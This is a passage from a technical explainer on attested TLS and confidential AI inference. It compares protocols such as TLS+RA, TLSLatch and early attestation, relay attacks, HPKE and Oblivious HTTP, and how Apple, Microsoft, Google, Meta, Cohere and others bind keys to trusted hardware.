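The linking hash doesn't include the certificate's key. The certificate and the quote therefore authenticate the session independently, and Weinhold and colleagues designed the protocol so that one still works if the other fails. An attacker who steals the certificate's key can impersonate the service only from a TEE of an accepted type that runs the approved software. An attacker who steals an attestation key can forge quotes but can't sign the handshake for the domain. The protocol doesn't protect against an attacker who has both keys.

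Keeping the certificate separate from the attestation also makes the servers easier to run. The certificate contains no attestation data, so the operator can get it from any certificate authority. The operator can also serve one domain from machines with different kinds of TEE.

OpenSSL offers exporters only after the handshake, which is too late for TLS+RA, so Weinhold and colleagues had to add a function to OpenSSL that computes the linking hash early enough. This doesn't change the TLS protocol itself, but anyone who uses TLS+RA has to maintain a modified library on both the client and the server.

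On the AMD machine, generating the quote took 6 milliseconds. With a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, the TLS+RA handshake took 5 percent longer than the plain TLS handshake. On a Raspberry Pi with a separate TPM chip, generating the quote took 210 milliseconds. Once the connection was open, data moved about as fast as with plain TLS, since TLS+RA adds no second layer of encryption.

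### TLSLatch and the server's key share

Gu and colleagues wanted the same protection without modifying the TLS library. TLSLatch, which they published in September 2026, therefore uses a value that anyone on the network can see, the server's key share Y = gʸ. The report data contains

b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

The group is the one used for the Diffie-Hellman arithmetic. The tag prevents an attacker from presenting a quote for a client's key share as a quote for a server's.

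An observer program inside the server's confidential VM watches the network traffic. When a ServerHello leaves the VM, the observer records the key share and the local connection that sent it. It attests only key shares it has recorded and never accepts one from a caller. Before it requests a quote, it checks that the connection is still active.

On the client's computer, a second program acts as a gate. It lets the ClientHello out and the server's reply in, then holds back everything else the client tries to send, including its Finished message. Meanwhile, the TLS library checks the certificate as usual. The gate obtains the quote, computes b from the ServerHello that arrived on this connection, and compares it with the quote. If the quote passes, the gate releases the waiting data and takes no further part in the connection. Otherwise, it discards the data.

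The lawyer could thus keep her client software, and the provider could keep its server software and certificates. Each would have to install one of the two programs, and the TLS connection would have to run all the way into the VM.

#### The security argument

Gu and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the network and has stolen the service's certificate key. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

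1. **Evidence.** An accepted quote authenticates the approved program and its report data. Nobody can forge a quote or find two inputs with the same hash, except with negligible probability.
2. **Provenance.** The observer endorses a key share only if the protected TLS software generated it and uses it for that connection. This software keeps y and all keys derived from it inside the TEE. The attacker has no copy of them and no accepted TEE that reveals requests to him.
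3. **Gate.** The client compares the quote with the key share in its own handshake. It releases request p in session s only if the quote and the ordinary TLS checks both pass, or Release(s, p) ⇒ EvidenceOK(s) ∧ TLSOK(s).
4. **TLS.** With fresh key shares whose secrets stay protected, TLS 1.3 keeps the request confidential even if the attacker has the certificate key.

The paper derives a lemma about provenance from its first three assumptions: the client releases a request only after encrypting it in a session where an accepted TEE has endorsed the server's key share.

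Let Yₛ be the server's share in the client's session. Since the client released the request, it must have accepted a quote that matches Yₛ. The approved program produced this quote to endorse a share Y\*, and it only endorses shares that the protected TLS software generated and uses. The hash computed from Yₛ equals the hash in the quote, which was computed from Y\*. Since the encoding is unambiguous and nobody can find collisions, Yₛ = Y\*.

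Given the fourth assumption, a stolen certificate key alone isn't enough to read the request. If the attacker substitutes his own key share, it doesn't match the quote, and if he forwards the genuine one, he doesn't have the corresponding secret. His chance of recovering a random ℓ-bit request is at most 2⁻ˡ, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible amount.

The argument covers only full handshakes. A client that resumes an earlier session relies on a secret from that session, so someone would have to define how that secret relates to an attested endpoint, and for how long. TLS also lets a returning client send early data with its ClientHello, before the server has replied. There is no new server key share to attest yet, so the gate would have nothing to check. Gu and colleagues therefore require session resumption and early data to be turned off.

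Once a connection passes the check, it stays accepted until it closes, even if TLS changes its encryption keys. If the lawyer's client software keeps one connection open all day, the morning's quote covers the whole day's requests.

#### Measurements on Hygon hardware

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a confidential VM with a processor from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon, using clients on three operating systems. With TLSLatch, a 1-kilobyte request took 56.9 to 65.5 percent less time than with TNG's nested tunnel. A 64-megabyte request took 43.8 to 82.4 percent less time than with Alibaba's scheme, in which the application encrypts the data a second time.

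| Client | TLSLatch, 1 KB request | 64 MB: extra time over plain TLS | 64 MB: time saved against Alibaba's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 ms | 4.6% | 82.4% |
| Windows | 13.04 ms | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| macOS | 10.53 ms | 0.4% | 43.8% |

The saving is largest on Linux, probably because that client had by far the fastest network link, so the second encryption took up a larger share of the total time. TLSLatch's developers ran these tests themselves and had to adapt the competing systems to Hygon's hardware.

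Alibaba's scheme was faster than TLSLatch for small requests because the client reuses an encryption key it has already agreed on with the server. Agreeing on that key the first time took 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. A contract's text is usually well under a megabyte, so the 64-megabyte result matters less to the lawyer than to someone who uploads recordings.

TLSLatch added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a small request compared with plain TLS. On Linux it took about the same time as TLS+RA. The added time stayed close to 4 milliseconds even with a network round trip of 100 milliseconds, because the server produces the quote during the handshake.

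The rate of new connections is a more serious limit. Generating a quote took about 3.4 milliseconds, and the server generated only one at a time. With 64 simultaneous requests, each on a new connection, TLSLatch completed 271 requests a second and TLS+RA completed 291, compared with about 3,100 for plain TLS. This would noticeably slow a service with many short connections, but might not noticeably slow one that handles many requests over each connection.

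TLSLatch has a batch mode for such services, which removes the gate and has the server attest several connections together every few seconds. This mode completed 94 percent as many requests as plain TLS. But on average, confirmation arrived 4.4 to 4.7 seconds after the oldest connection in a batch. If confirmation failed, the lawyer would learn only after sending her contract that it had gone to the wrong machine.

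### The dispute over early attestation

The IETF's SEAT working group has to decide which approach to standardise. The charter the IETF announced allows new TLS extensions but rules out changing existing messages, adding messages or changing how TLS derives its keys. The solution must also let the client get fresh evidence for each connection.

Sheffer and colleagues want to attest during the handshake, which they call early attestation. They argue that the client then knows both the server's identity and the state of its software as soon as the connection opens. The TLS library handles all of the attestation, so applications need little more than new configuration, and security doesn't depend on application code, which tends to get less scrutiny.

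With attestation after the handshake, the connection opens before the client has checked the quote, and a careless application might send the contract before then. Participants raised this problem at the group's first meeting in November 2025, whose minutes are in the IETF's *SEAT* (2025). A library could solve it by giving the application the connection only after the quote passes, but every implementation would have to do this correctly.

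Supporters of the later exchange want to leave the handshake unchanged. In slides signed Usama and Tiru (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar and Tirumaleswar Reddy of Nokia argue that keeping TLS and attestation separate is simpler and builds on methods that researchers have already verified. The two camps overlap, since Reddy also co-wrote the early-attestation draft.

Sardar also objects that early attestation doesn't remove the need for a later exchange. On a long connection the client will want new evidence from time to time, so developers would have to build both. Sheffer and colleagues haven't settled how to provide this evidence, but they list three options: carrying it in a message that renews the connection's keys, using another proposed message that replaces a certificate, or opening a new connection.

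#### Does the value have to be secret?

The sharpest disagreement concerns relay attacks. In the sixth revision of their draft, Sheffer and colleagues calculate an "attestation binder" for the server in two steps. With F for a standard TLS derivation function:

base = F(0, "attestation base", H(ClientHello, ServerHello))

binder = F(base, "attestation", H(K))

The TEE includes the binder in the quote. In TLS, the first input of F is normally a secret, but here it is a string of zeros. Anyone who has the two hello messages and the server's public key can therefore compute the binder.

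In April, Sardar (2026) told the TLS working group in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that evidence can be relayed unless an exporter ties it to the connection. Weinhold and colleagues had similarly written in the TLS+RA paper that a hash over public messages alone would make a relay possible. Four of the people who wrote that paper, including Sheffer, are now among the five authors listed on the early-attestation draft, whose binding contains no secret.

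Sheffer and colleagues reply that the binder must be unique to the connection but doesn't have to be secret. Both sides contribute fresh random values and key shares to the hello messages, so neither can reproduce the messages of another connection. They conclude that the binder protects against relays as well as an exporter does.

Their reasoning is convincing if the whole TLS endpoint runs inside the TEE. Weinhold and colleagues explain that TLS+RA stops a relay because the attacker's two connections have different Diffie-Hellman secrets. But the two connections also have different key shares, and therefore different hello messages, so a public hash of those messages reveals the mismatch just as well. The binder leaves out the messages after ServerHello, but TLS protects these with keys derived from the shared secret. An attacker who passes both hello messages through unchanged can't alter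 the rest of the handshake without breaking the key exchange.

The published attacks don't settle the question either. Sardar and his co-authors tested seven combinations of nonces, public keys and the early exporter, none of which included the ServerHello. Sheffer and colleagues argue the other side in prose and acknowledge that the security properties still need formal validation.

Their argument is weaker if only the identity key is inside the TEE, which this draft and its predecessor both permit. The TEE then receives the hash of the handshake messages from software that the operator controls. It can check that K is its own key, but not that the handshake was its own. A secret wouldn't help, because the software at the server's end of the connection has access to all the connection's secrets.

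| Design | Session value in the report data | Includes the client's contribution | Requires a secret to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sardar's proposal, Cocos AI 0.9.0 | Exported value | Yes | Yes |
| TLS+RA | Hello messages and Diffie-Hellman secret | Yes | Yes |
| Early attestation, sixth revision | Hello messages | Yes | No |
| TLSLatch | Server's key share | No | No |

#### Does TLSLatch meet the objection?

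TLSLatch also binds a public value. Like the early-attestation binder, it stops the ordinary relay because the attacker's key share differs from the one the TEE endorses. But TLSLatch depends more heavily on its assumption about provenance, because the program that requests the quote isn't the one that terminates the TLS connection.

Suppose the approved VM also contains a program that forwards network connections. An attacker with the certificate key routes the lawyer's connection through this program to his own machine. His ServerHello then leaves the VM through a local connection, and the observer might endorse his key share even though the TEE doesn't know the corresponding secret. If the report data had to include gˣʸ, software in the VM couldn't compute it for a connection it only forwards. Including the secret therefore helps here, because it shows that the software behind the quote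 took part in the key exchange.

The provenance assumption rules this attack out, but the hardware doesn't enforce that assumption. Gu and colleagues point out that observing packets doesn't prove that a key stays inside the TEE, so they rely on the approved operating system, TLS library and observer to keep it there. Whoever approves the VM's image has to make sure that no program in it can send somebody else's ServerHello on a connection that the observer would attest.

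The formula for b also contains nothing from the client. An attacker who obtained an old y, the quote for Y and the certificate key could therefore send the same Y to later clients, and b would match each time. The attack would fail if the client also required its own nonce in the quote. Gu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody copies y, which is reasonable because TLS software normally erases it soon after use. The other three designs include the client's key share or a value derived from it, so an old quote wouldn't match a new connection even if y had leaked.

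#### Where the working group stands

Sheffer and colleagues submitted the first version of the early-attestation draft on 9 January 2026. It added a new message to the handshake, which the charter forbids, and the chairs described the initial proposal as out of scope in their slides on the IETF site. Sardar (2026), in *Early Attestation is Broken*, disputed the draft's security claims. He also complained that the draft had received two-thirds of the time at an interim meeting and that the organisers had refused his request to present the alternative.

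A 1 March revision of the draft moved the evidence into an extension of the Certificate message, and later that month its authors asked the group to adopt the draft. Adoption would make it a working document of the group but would not approve it as a standard. According to the minutes (IETF, *SEAT Working Group meeting*), 50 people took part. In a poll that excluded the authors, 7 said they had read the latest revision and 19 said they had not. Six considered a separate document on use cases ready for adoption, nobody opposed it and 13 had no opinion. The chairs planned to judge the competing designs against these use cases after the group adopted that document.

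In *SEAT Architecture*, Ritz and several co-authors (July 2026) proposed common terms and a common security argument for both approaches. In slides for that month's IETF meeting, they treated attestation during and after the handshake as two ways of observing a TLS key derivation that neither may change. A group that adopted this view could standardise both approaches.

Sheffer and colleagues added their argument about relay attacks in the 5 August revision of their draft. The draft's public history up to that date does not show that the group had adopted it. Critics replied on 5 September with a draft that collects the security advisories as evidence that early attestation fails in practice, even against attackers without physical access to the machine. The IETF next meets in November 2026.

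## How do AI services bind keys when TLS ends at a gateway?

Attested TLS protects the lawyer's contract only if her connection runs all the way into the TEE. At a large service, it usually ends earlier, at a gateway that decrypts her request, checks who is calling, counts usage for billing and picks a server with the right model and spare capacity. A load balancer that can't decrypt requests has to assign the whole connection to one server, even if that server later falls behind. Ending TLS at the gateway also keeps the domain's certificate on a few machines instead of on every model server.

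Such a gateway can read everything, like the proxy that copied the contract. It can also leak data by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the cloud service behind the company's AI features, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of requests during troubleshooting.

The client can keep the gateway from reading the prompt by encrypting it a second time, to a public key whose private half is in the TEE, and sending the ciphertext inside an ordinary HTTPS request. Gu and colleagues describe this arrangement as an outer TLS connection that ends at the gateway and an inner encrypted payload that reaches the confidential VM. The gateway can still read the routing headers. The quote has to cover the inner layer's key, but the gateway's TLS key doesn't need a quote.

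### Encrypting a prompt to a public key

A common method for the inner layer is hybrid public-key encryption (HPKE), published in 2022 as RFC 9180. It is "hybrid" because a public-key step produces a secret key, with which a faster cipher then encrypts the data. In its usual form, HPKE is a Diffie-Hellman exchange in which the receiver has chosen its number in advance. Let s be the TEE's private key and S = gˢ the public key whose hash is in the quote:

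1. The client picks a new secret e and computes E = gᵉ.
2. It computes Sᵉ = gᵉˢ and derives an encryption key k = KDF(gᵉˢ, E, S, info). KDF is a key derivation function, and info is a text that identifies the application.
3. It encrypts the prompt p as c = Enc(k, p), using a cipher that also detects changes.
4. It sends E and c.
5. The TEE computes Eˢ = gᵉˢ, derives the same k and decrypts c.

With the toy numbers used earlier, the TEE publishes 24 in advance, the client sends 3, and both arrive at 7.

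The client can encrypt the prompt in its first message, without waiting for a signature from the TEE.

The disadvantage is that s stays the same for many requests. With HPKE, anyone who gets s can decrypt every recorded request encrypted to S, whereas a thief who steals a certificate's private key in TLS 1.3 can't use it to decrypt recorded sessions. The operator's own gateway handles all the HPKE ciphertexts, so the operator could keep copies and decrypt them if s later leaked. The key's lifetime therefore matters more here than in TLS, and the TEE has to erase old private keys as well as generate new ones.

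HPKE also doesn't prevent replays between separate requests. The gateway could submit the same E and c twice, and the TEE would decrypt both. If the request is for a summary, this wastes some compute, but an agent asked to make a payment might make it twice. Services have to prevent replays separately, for example with single-use tokens or a list of requests already seen.

The second layer of encryption takes work in proportion to the amount of data sent. The client of Alibaba's Confidential MaaS ("model as a service") encrypts the payload with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, then encodes the result as Base64 text, which makes it a third larger. When Gu and colleagues uploaded 64 megabytes from Linux, Alibaba's client component used 365 milliseconds of processor time and about 700 megabytes of memory. TLSLatch, which leaves the data path after its check, used little more than a millisecond and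 under 6 megabytes. Gu and colleagues attribute the memory use of Alibaba's component to how it buffers and converts the payload, so a better implementation could use less.

### Oblivious HTTP

Encryption hides the contract from the gateway, but the gateway still sees the lawyer's IP address. Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), published in 2024 as RFC 9458, adds a relay run by a different company. The relay sees her address but can't decrypt her request, while the OHTTP gateway decrypts the request but sees only the relay's address. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that this works only if the two companies don't exchange address information.

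If the OHTTP gateway runs inside the TEE, the lawyer's prompt travels as follows:

1. Her client fetches the public key S, an identifier for it and a list of supported algorithms, together with a quote. It checks the quote and compares the key's hash with the report data.
2. It writes the HTTP request that contains the contract in a compact binary form and encrypts it with HPKE.
3. It sends the key identifier, E and c to the relay over TLS.
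4. The relay forwards them over its own TLS connection to the service's load balancer.
5. The load balancer ends this connection, finds ciphertext and a few headers, and passes the ciphertext to a server that has s.
6. Software in the TEE decrypts the request, and the model writes the summary.
7. The TEE picks a random value r, derives a response key from r, E and the secret of the HPKE exchange, and encrypts the summary.
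8. The load balancer and the relay pass r and the ciphertext back. The client derives the same response key and decrypts the summary.

RFC 9458 encrypts each response as a single message, which doesn't suit a chatbot that shows words as the model produces them. The IETF has worked on an extension that encrypts a message in chunks.

If the operator gives every client a different public key, the key identifier reveals who is calling, even through the relay. Clients need a way to confirm that they all received the same key, such as fetching it from a third party.

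OHTTP alone doesn't protect the prompt from the service's operator, because the OHTTP gateway may be an ordinary server. Apple runs its privacy gateways outside the protected environment, so an Apple device encrypts the prompt separately for the machine that runs the model. Cohere's confidential VMs decrypt OHTTP requests themselves. The lawyer has to find out which key the quote covers to know who can read her contract.

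### A key for each node: Apple and Alibaba

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Each server, which Apple calls a node, has its own key for decrypting requests. Apple says the node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, prevents anyone from copying or extracting this key.

The device asks Apple's load balancer for nodes and gets back a small set that is probably ready to process the request. It checks each node, encrypts the prompt p once with a random payload key k, and encrypts k separately for each of the m nodes that pass:

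c = Enc(k, p) and wᵢ = Wrap(Sᵢ, k) for i = 1, …, m

Any of these nodes can recover k from its own wᵢ and decrypt the prompt. The device sends the contract to no other node, even if all m are busy.

The device makes two checks itself. The node must have a certificate, which Apple issues after several teams, watched by an outside observer, have inspected the hardware. The node's measurement must also match a software release in a public log. Because of the certificate, an attacker who breaks genuine hardware of the same type can't divert requests to it unless Apple has admitted that machine to the service. Gu and colleagues caution that how a provider grants authorisation determines whether it is an independent barrier. Apple makes the chips, certifies the nodes, runs the service and writes the device software that makes these checks. A user who worries about Apple itself therefore depends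 on outside researchers to notice if any of these parts doesn't work as it should.

Giving each node its own key limits what an attacker can read by compromising one node. If each request is encrypted to m of the service's n nodes, and the load balancer chooses those nodes evenly, a compromised node can decrypt m/n of all requests. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 nodes and sets of five, that is 0.5%. An attacker who also controls the load balancer could have it offer the compromised node more often, though Apple says statistical audits can detect biased selection. The attacker couldn't target a particular user, because the load balancer doesn't know which requests are theirs.

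#### What the tokens reveal

Apple uses blind signatures to serve only its own devices without learning which device is calling. The issuer signs a token without seeing it, so it can't recognise the token later. A device first obtains a long-lived token that proves it may use the service, then exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens. The device attaches a one-time token to the outside of each request for Apple's gateway to check, and encrypts the long-lived token along with the prompt for the node.

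Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5. They confirmed that devices use the published protocol, but found that the tokens don't work quite as expected. A one-time token normally contains a random nonce. Apple's devices compute it instead:

nonce = SHA-256(long-lived token ‖ salt)

Anyone who has the two tokens and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request, so the user relies on the node's software not to record them.

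The researchers could also use the same one-time token two to five times. Apple's servers accepted tokens copied from another Mac, and they accepted long-lived tokens with invalid signatures, although the published source code includes a signature check. These flaws don't let anybody decrypt a prompt, but they mean the running service differs from its documentation.

The user is not involved in this process. The operating system decides in the background whether to send a task to the cloud, and Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that restricts tasks to local models.

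#### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, on Intel TDX machines with NVIDIA processors, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that on Google Cloud, a separate confidential VM, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the program that parses requests doesn't immediately get them. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer.

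#### Alibaba's node key

Alibaba's Confidential MaaS also has a key pair for each node, held in the node's protected memory. The quote covers the public key, which the client uses to agree on fresh session keys with that node. The developer can add Alibaba's library to the application or run a separate proxy that encrypts for the application.

According to Gu and colleagues, Alibaba's client accepts hardware based on the vendor's certificates, without a provider's list of admitted machines like Apple's. An attacker who wants to divert a request to their own compromised machine must still pass the client's check of the service's TLS certificate. Gu and colleagues classify the attested keys of both Alibaba's and Apple's services as periodically renewed.

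### A shared key and the service that releases it

When each node has its own key, the client has to collect and check quotes before it can encrypt anything, and has to start again if the chosen nodes fail. A shared key avoids this because the client encrypts to one public key for the whole service, and any node with a copy of the private key can decrypt the request.

Somebody then has to decide which nodes get a copy. In attestation-gated key release, a key service holds the private key and gives it only to nodes whose quotes pass a policy. Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms*, propose a general message sequence for this at the IETF. The node is the attester, as usual, but the relying party is now the key service instead of the lawyer's client. In the background-check model, the exchange runs as follows:

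1. The node asks the key service for the private key and includes an identifier for this exchange.
2. The key service asks a verifier to appraise the node and supplies a nonce.
3. The node sends the verifier evidence that covers the nonce, the identifier and a public key of its own, T.
4. The verifier appraises the evidence and sends the key service a result that contains the same three values.
5. The key service compares the result with its policy and encrypts the private key to T.
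6. The node decrypts it inside the TEE.

As in TLS, the evidence has to cover the public key. Otherwise a machine between the node and the key service could substitute its own key for T, receive the service's private key and read the prompts of every client that uses it. Xia and colleagues also require the key service to use each result only for the exchange whose identifier it contains, which prevents anyone from mixing messages from different exchanges.

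In this design, the lawyer's client never receives the node's quote, so it relies on the key service, its policy and everyone who can change that policy. If the policy admits one faulty program, a node running that program can obtain the key and leak prompts, while the public key looks the same to the client.

#### Microsoft's confidential inferencing

Microsoft announced confidential inferencing for Azure in 2024, starting with Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. In Microsoft's published design, a key service that itself runs in TEEs generates the HPKE keys and renews them periodically. The client fetches the current public key together with evidence that this service manages it under a stated release policy, and checks that evidence before sending anything.

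Microsoft's attestation service checks the confidential VM that runs the model and issues a signed token. The VM presents the token to the key service, which encrypts the private key to a key in the VM's virtual TPM. The VM can keep the private key in memory for later requests. The OHTTP gateway runs inside the protected environment. A client can hide its address by using a relay outside Azure.

Microsoft runs the machines, the service that appraises them and the service that releases the key. The client can check the key service directly, but for the nodes it has to rely on the release policy. Microsoft records policy changes in a ledger that outsiders can inspect.

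#### One quote for many programs

Companies also use attestation-gated release to protect a model from the customer who runs it. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a developer who licenses an expensive model to a customer. The customer receives encrypted weights, and a key broker in a confidential VM releases the decryption key only to the approved program running in a TEE.

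Confidential AI runs its workloads on a version of Kubernetes, software that distributes programs in packages called containers across many servers. Its quotes cover the whole server at launch, before anyone knows which containers the server will run, so two containers on one server have the same measurement. If the broker checked only this measurement, any container on an approved server could obtain another container's key. The company also can't rely on the Kubernetes control system to identify the calling container, because the operator controls that system. The broker therefore needs a separate, trustworthy identity for each workload. It refuses the key even to the right container if that container was started with the wrong options.

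#### Cohere: replicas that share keys

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added an encrypted version to Model Vault, its hosting service for dedicated models, on 16 September 2026. The design combines node keys with shared keys. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, each confidential VM generates an OHTTP key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. It then shares the private key with other VMs in the same deployment that pass attestation, so that any of them can answer a request. Cohere renews the keys periodically.

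A proxy program on the customer's side encrypts the requests. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes different checks for the two types of processor:

- **AMD SEV-SNP.** The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the public key, and checks the processor's evidence itself. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the graphics processor's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, and the proxy checks the signature on the result.
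- **Intel TDX.** Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks this token and the link to the public key.

Kerner was unsure whether verification happens once at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the fresh check on AMD machines happens when the key is fetched. Several requests may therefore depend on one check.

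The customer doesn't check every replica that has the key. Cohere argues that any VM with the shared key must have passed attestation, but this is true only if no VM has leaked the key. An attacker who extracts it from one replica can read every request encrypted with that key, however many replicas there are. Apple gives each node its own key, so the share of requests exposed by one stolen key falls as the number of nodes grows. Cohere limits the damage by giving each customer a separate deployment.

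Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says Cohere can still see the name of the requested model, the time and size of each request, and figures such as latency and server load. Cohere describes no relay run by another company, so its load balancer presumably receives the customer's address too. Even with a relay, Cohere would know the identity of a customer with its own deployment. Cohere's *Security Model* adds that whoever runs the infrastructure can stop or restart the service.

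### Attested sessions behind a relay: Meta and Google

Meta and Google use relays to hide the user's address, but protect the prompt with an interactive session instead of a key that many requests share.

Meta's Private Processing, which its engineers described in April 2025, provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The phone fetches OHTTP keys from a content network run by another company and connects through an outside relay to Meta's gateway. Inside this connection, the phone opens an RA-TLS session with a confidential VM and checks the VM's measurement against a ledger kept by a third party. The OHTTP keys protect only the outer path. The keys that encrypt the messages come from the RA-TLS handshake and last for one session.

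Private Processing therefore depends on how its handshake ties the quote to the session. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered it vulnerable to relay attacks, so they evidently knew of no fix. An attacker would first have to obtain the private TLS key of a VM that WhatsApp accepts. The relay would also make it difficult for him to single out one person by address, but he could still read the messages of any users who reached him.

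Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on phones. According to Google's November 2025 technical brief, the phone uses Noise, a framework for building key exchanges, to set up an encrypted session with a front-end server in a TEE. It checks the server's attestation with Google's Oak software. The front end then forwards the request over further encrypted connections to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips.

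The phone checks only the front end. The machines behind it check one another's credentials, which Google issues after comparing each machine's attestation with internal reference values. The user therefore relies on the front end's software and Google's reference values to verify the machine that runs the model. Relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address, and Google says it discards the data when the session ends.

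Google now plans to let Private AI Compute remember information across a user's devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). The stored data has to remain readable in later sessions, probably on different servers, so some key has to last longer than a session. Google will need a rule for which servers may use that key.

### Routers to other companies' models

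The lawyer's firm might also use a router, a service that offers models from several providers through one address. Her TLS connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider, so the router's operator can read all the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about coding agents, which run commands that the model suggests. A malicious router can copy passwords from the traffic or replace a harmless command with one that installs the attacker's software. It can also limit these attacks to certain conditions, so that an auditor who sends a few test requests notices nothing.

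Their router, AEGIS, moves the part that handles prompts into an enclave and leaves the rest on the operator's ordinary server:

1. A small program on the client's computer checks the enclave's measurement and the link between the quote and the enclave's TLS key. Only then does it release the prompt, over a TLS connection that ends in the enclave.
2. The enclave sends the ordinary server the client's credential for the router and the name of the requested model, but not the prompt.
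3. The ordinary server chooses a provider account and returns its name and access credential. It can't supply a network address, because the measured software contains a fixed list of destinations.
4. The enclave opens a normal TLS connection to the provider, sends the prompt unchanged and passes the answer back.
5. It reports the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), the status and the delay to the ordinary server for billing.

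The AEGIS router adds about 6 milliseconds per request, and only 851 lines of its code handle prompts. In tests, four types of attack succeeded against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS.

Xie and colleagues define precisely what the operator may still learn. Let L(p) be everything visible from outside when the client sends prompt p, including the lengths of the prompt and answer, their timing, the chosen account and the number of tokens. Suppose the client sends one of two prompts, p₀ or p₁, chosen at random. The design should then satisfy

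L(p₀) = L(p₁) ⇒ |Pr[operator guesses correctly] − ½| is negligible

The operator can't distinguish two prompts whose encrypted traffic looks the same, but can still tell a one-line question from a long contract because AEGIS doesn't pad messages or disguise their timing.

The provider behind the router receives the full prompt in plaintext, along with any files and tool results the client software sends. It sees the router's account credential instead of the lawyer's, but this hides little if the contract names her client. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, and the enclave in the router identifies it only by an ordinary TLS certificate. The enclave could in principle also check a quote from the provider, but AEGIS deliberately requires nothing new from providers. The lawyer's software can therefore verify what forwards the contract, but not what happens to it afterwards.

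### The services compared

| Service | Where the private key is | How long the key lasts | Who checks the quote | What the operator could still see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Each node's Secure Enclave; a separate confidential VM on Google Cloud | Renewed periodically | User's device, which also requires Apple's certificate | Routing data, tokens, size and timing |
| Alibaba Confidential MaaS | Each node | Renewed periodically, with fresh session keys | Client's library or proxy | Client's address, size and timing |
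| Microsoft confidential inferencing | Key service and every approved node | Renewed periodically | Client for the key service; Microsoft's services for the nodes | Size and timing, and the address unless the client uses a relay |
| Meta Private Processing | Confidential VM | Session keys last one session | User's phone, using a third party's ledger | Size and timing |
| Google Private AI Compute | Front-end server's TEE | Session keys last one session | User's phone for the front end; Google for the servers behind it | Size and timing |
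| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted | Confidential VMs of one customer | Renewed periodically | Customer's proxy on AMD, with NVIDIA for the graphics processor; Intel's service on TDX | Model name, size, timing and server load |
| AEGIS router | Router's enclave | Session keys last one connection | Program on the client's computer | Router: account, model, size, timing and token counts. Provider: the whole prompt |

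## What does an attested key say about the software and the model behind it?

Clients of all these services identify the software behind the key by its measurement, a hash that can't be reversed to recover the program. The lawyer can't tell from the hash whether the program discards her contract after summarising it or sends a copy to a competitor. She can learn what the program does from its measurement only if somebody has found and read the source code and files that produce it.

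### From source code to a measurement

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same files, byte for byte. An auditor can then check a reference value without relying on the developer who published it:

1. She downloads the source code and a list of the exact compiler and library versions.
2. She builds the VM image.
3. She computes the measurement that the platform would take of this image at launch.
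4. She compares the result with the reference value.

Most software fails this test unless its developers prepare for it. Compilers and packaging tools often write the date or the build directory's name into their output, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. One different byte changes the whole hash, so the auditor can't tell from the hash whether the difference is a harmless timestamp or a backdoor. For a VM image, the developers have to remove such differences from the kernel, the file system and perhaps hundreds of packages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a security company's account of its audit of Meta's Private Processing, reports that Meta has made progress but full reproducibility remains difficult.

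The third step also requires details of the launch. An SEV-SNP measurement covers the initial state of each virtual processor, so the same image has different measurements with 8 and 16 virtual processors. If the cloud company supplies the virtual firmware, the auditor also needs the firmware's source code or has to trust the hash the company provides.

Few clients will rebuild an image themselves. They usually get the reference values from the developer, who can sign the list so that clients accept new releases without needing an update. In Trustee, an open-source verifier that *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) extends, a separate service supplies these values.

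A signature shows who approved a measurement, but the developer could still sign a special version of the software that copies prompts and send that signature only to the lawyer's client software. Her client would accept it, and nobody else would see the signature. Someone who stole the signing key could do the same.

### Apple's log of software releases

A transparency log makes such a targeted release visible. It is a public list that its operator can extend but can't shorten or alter without leaving evidence. The client accepts a measurement only with proof that the log contains it.

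Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a hash tree. For four releases R₁ to R₄, the operator computes

hᵢ = H(0 ‖ Rᵢ)

a = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂) and b = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)

and signs the root. To prove that R₃ is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and a. The client computes h₃ from the release, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof takes two hashes for four releases and only 20 for a million. A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

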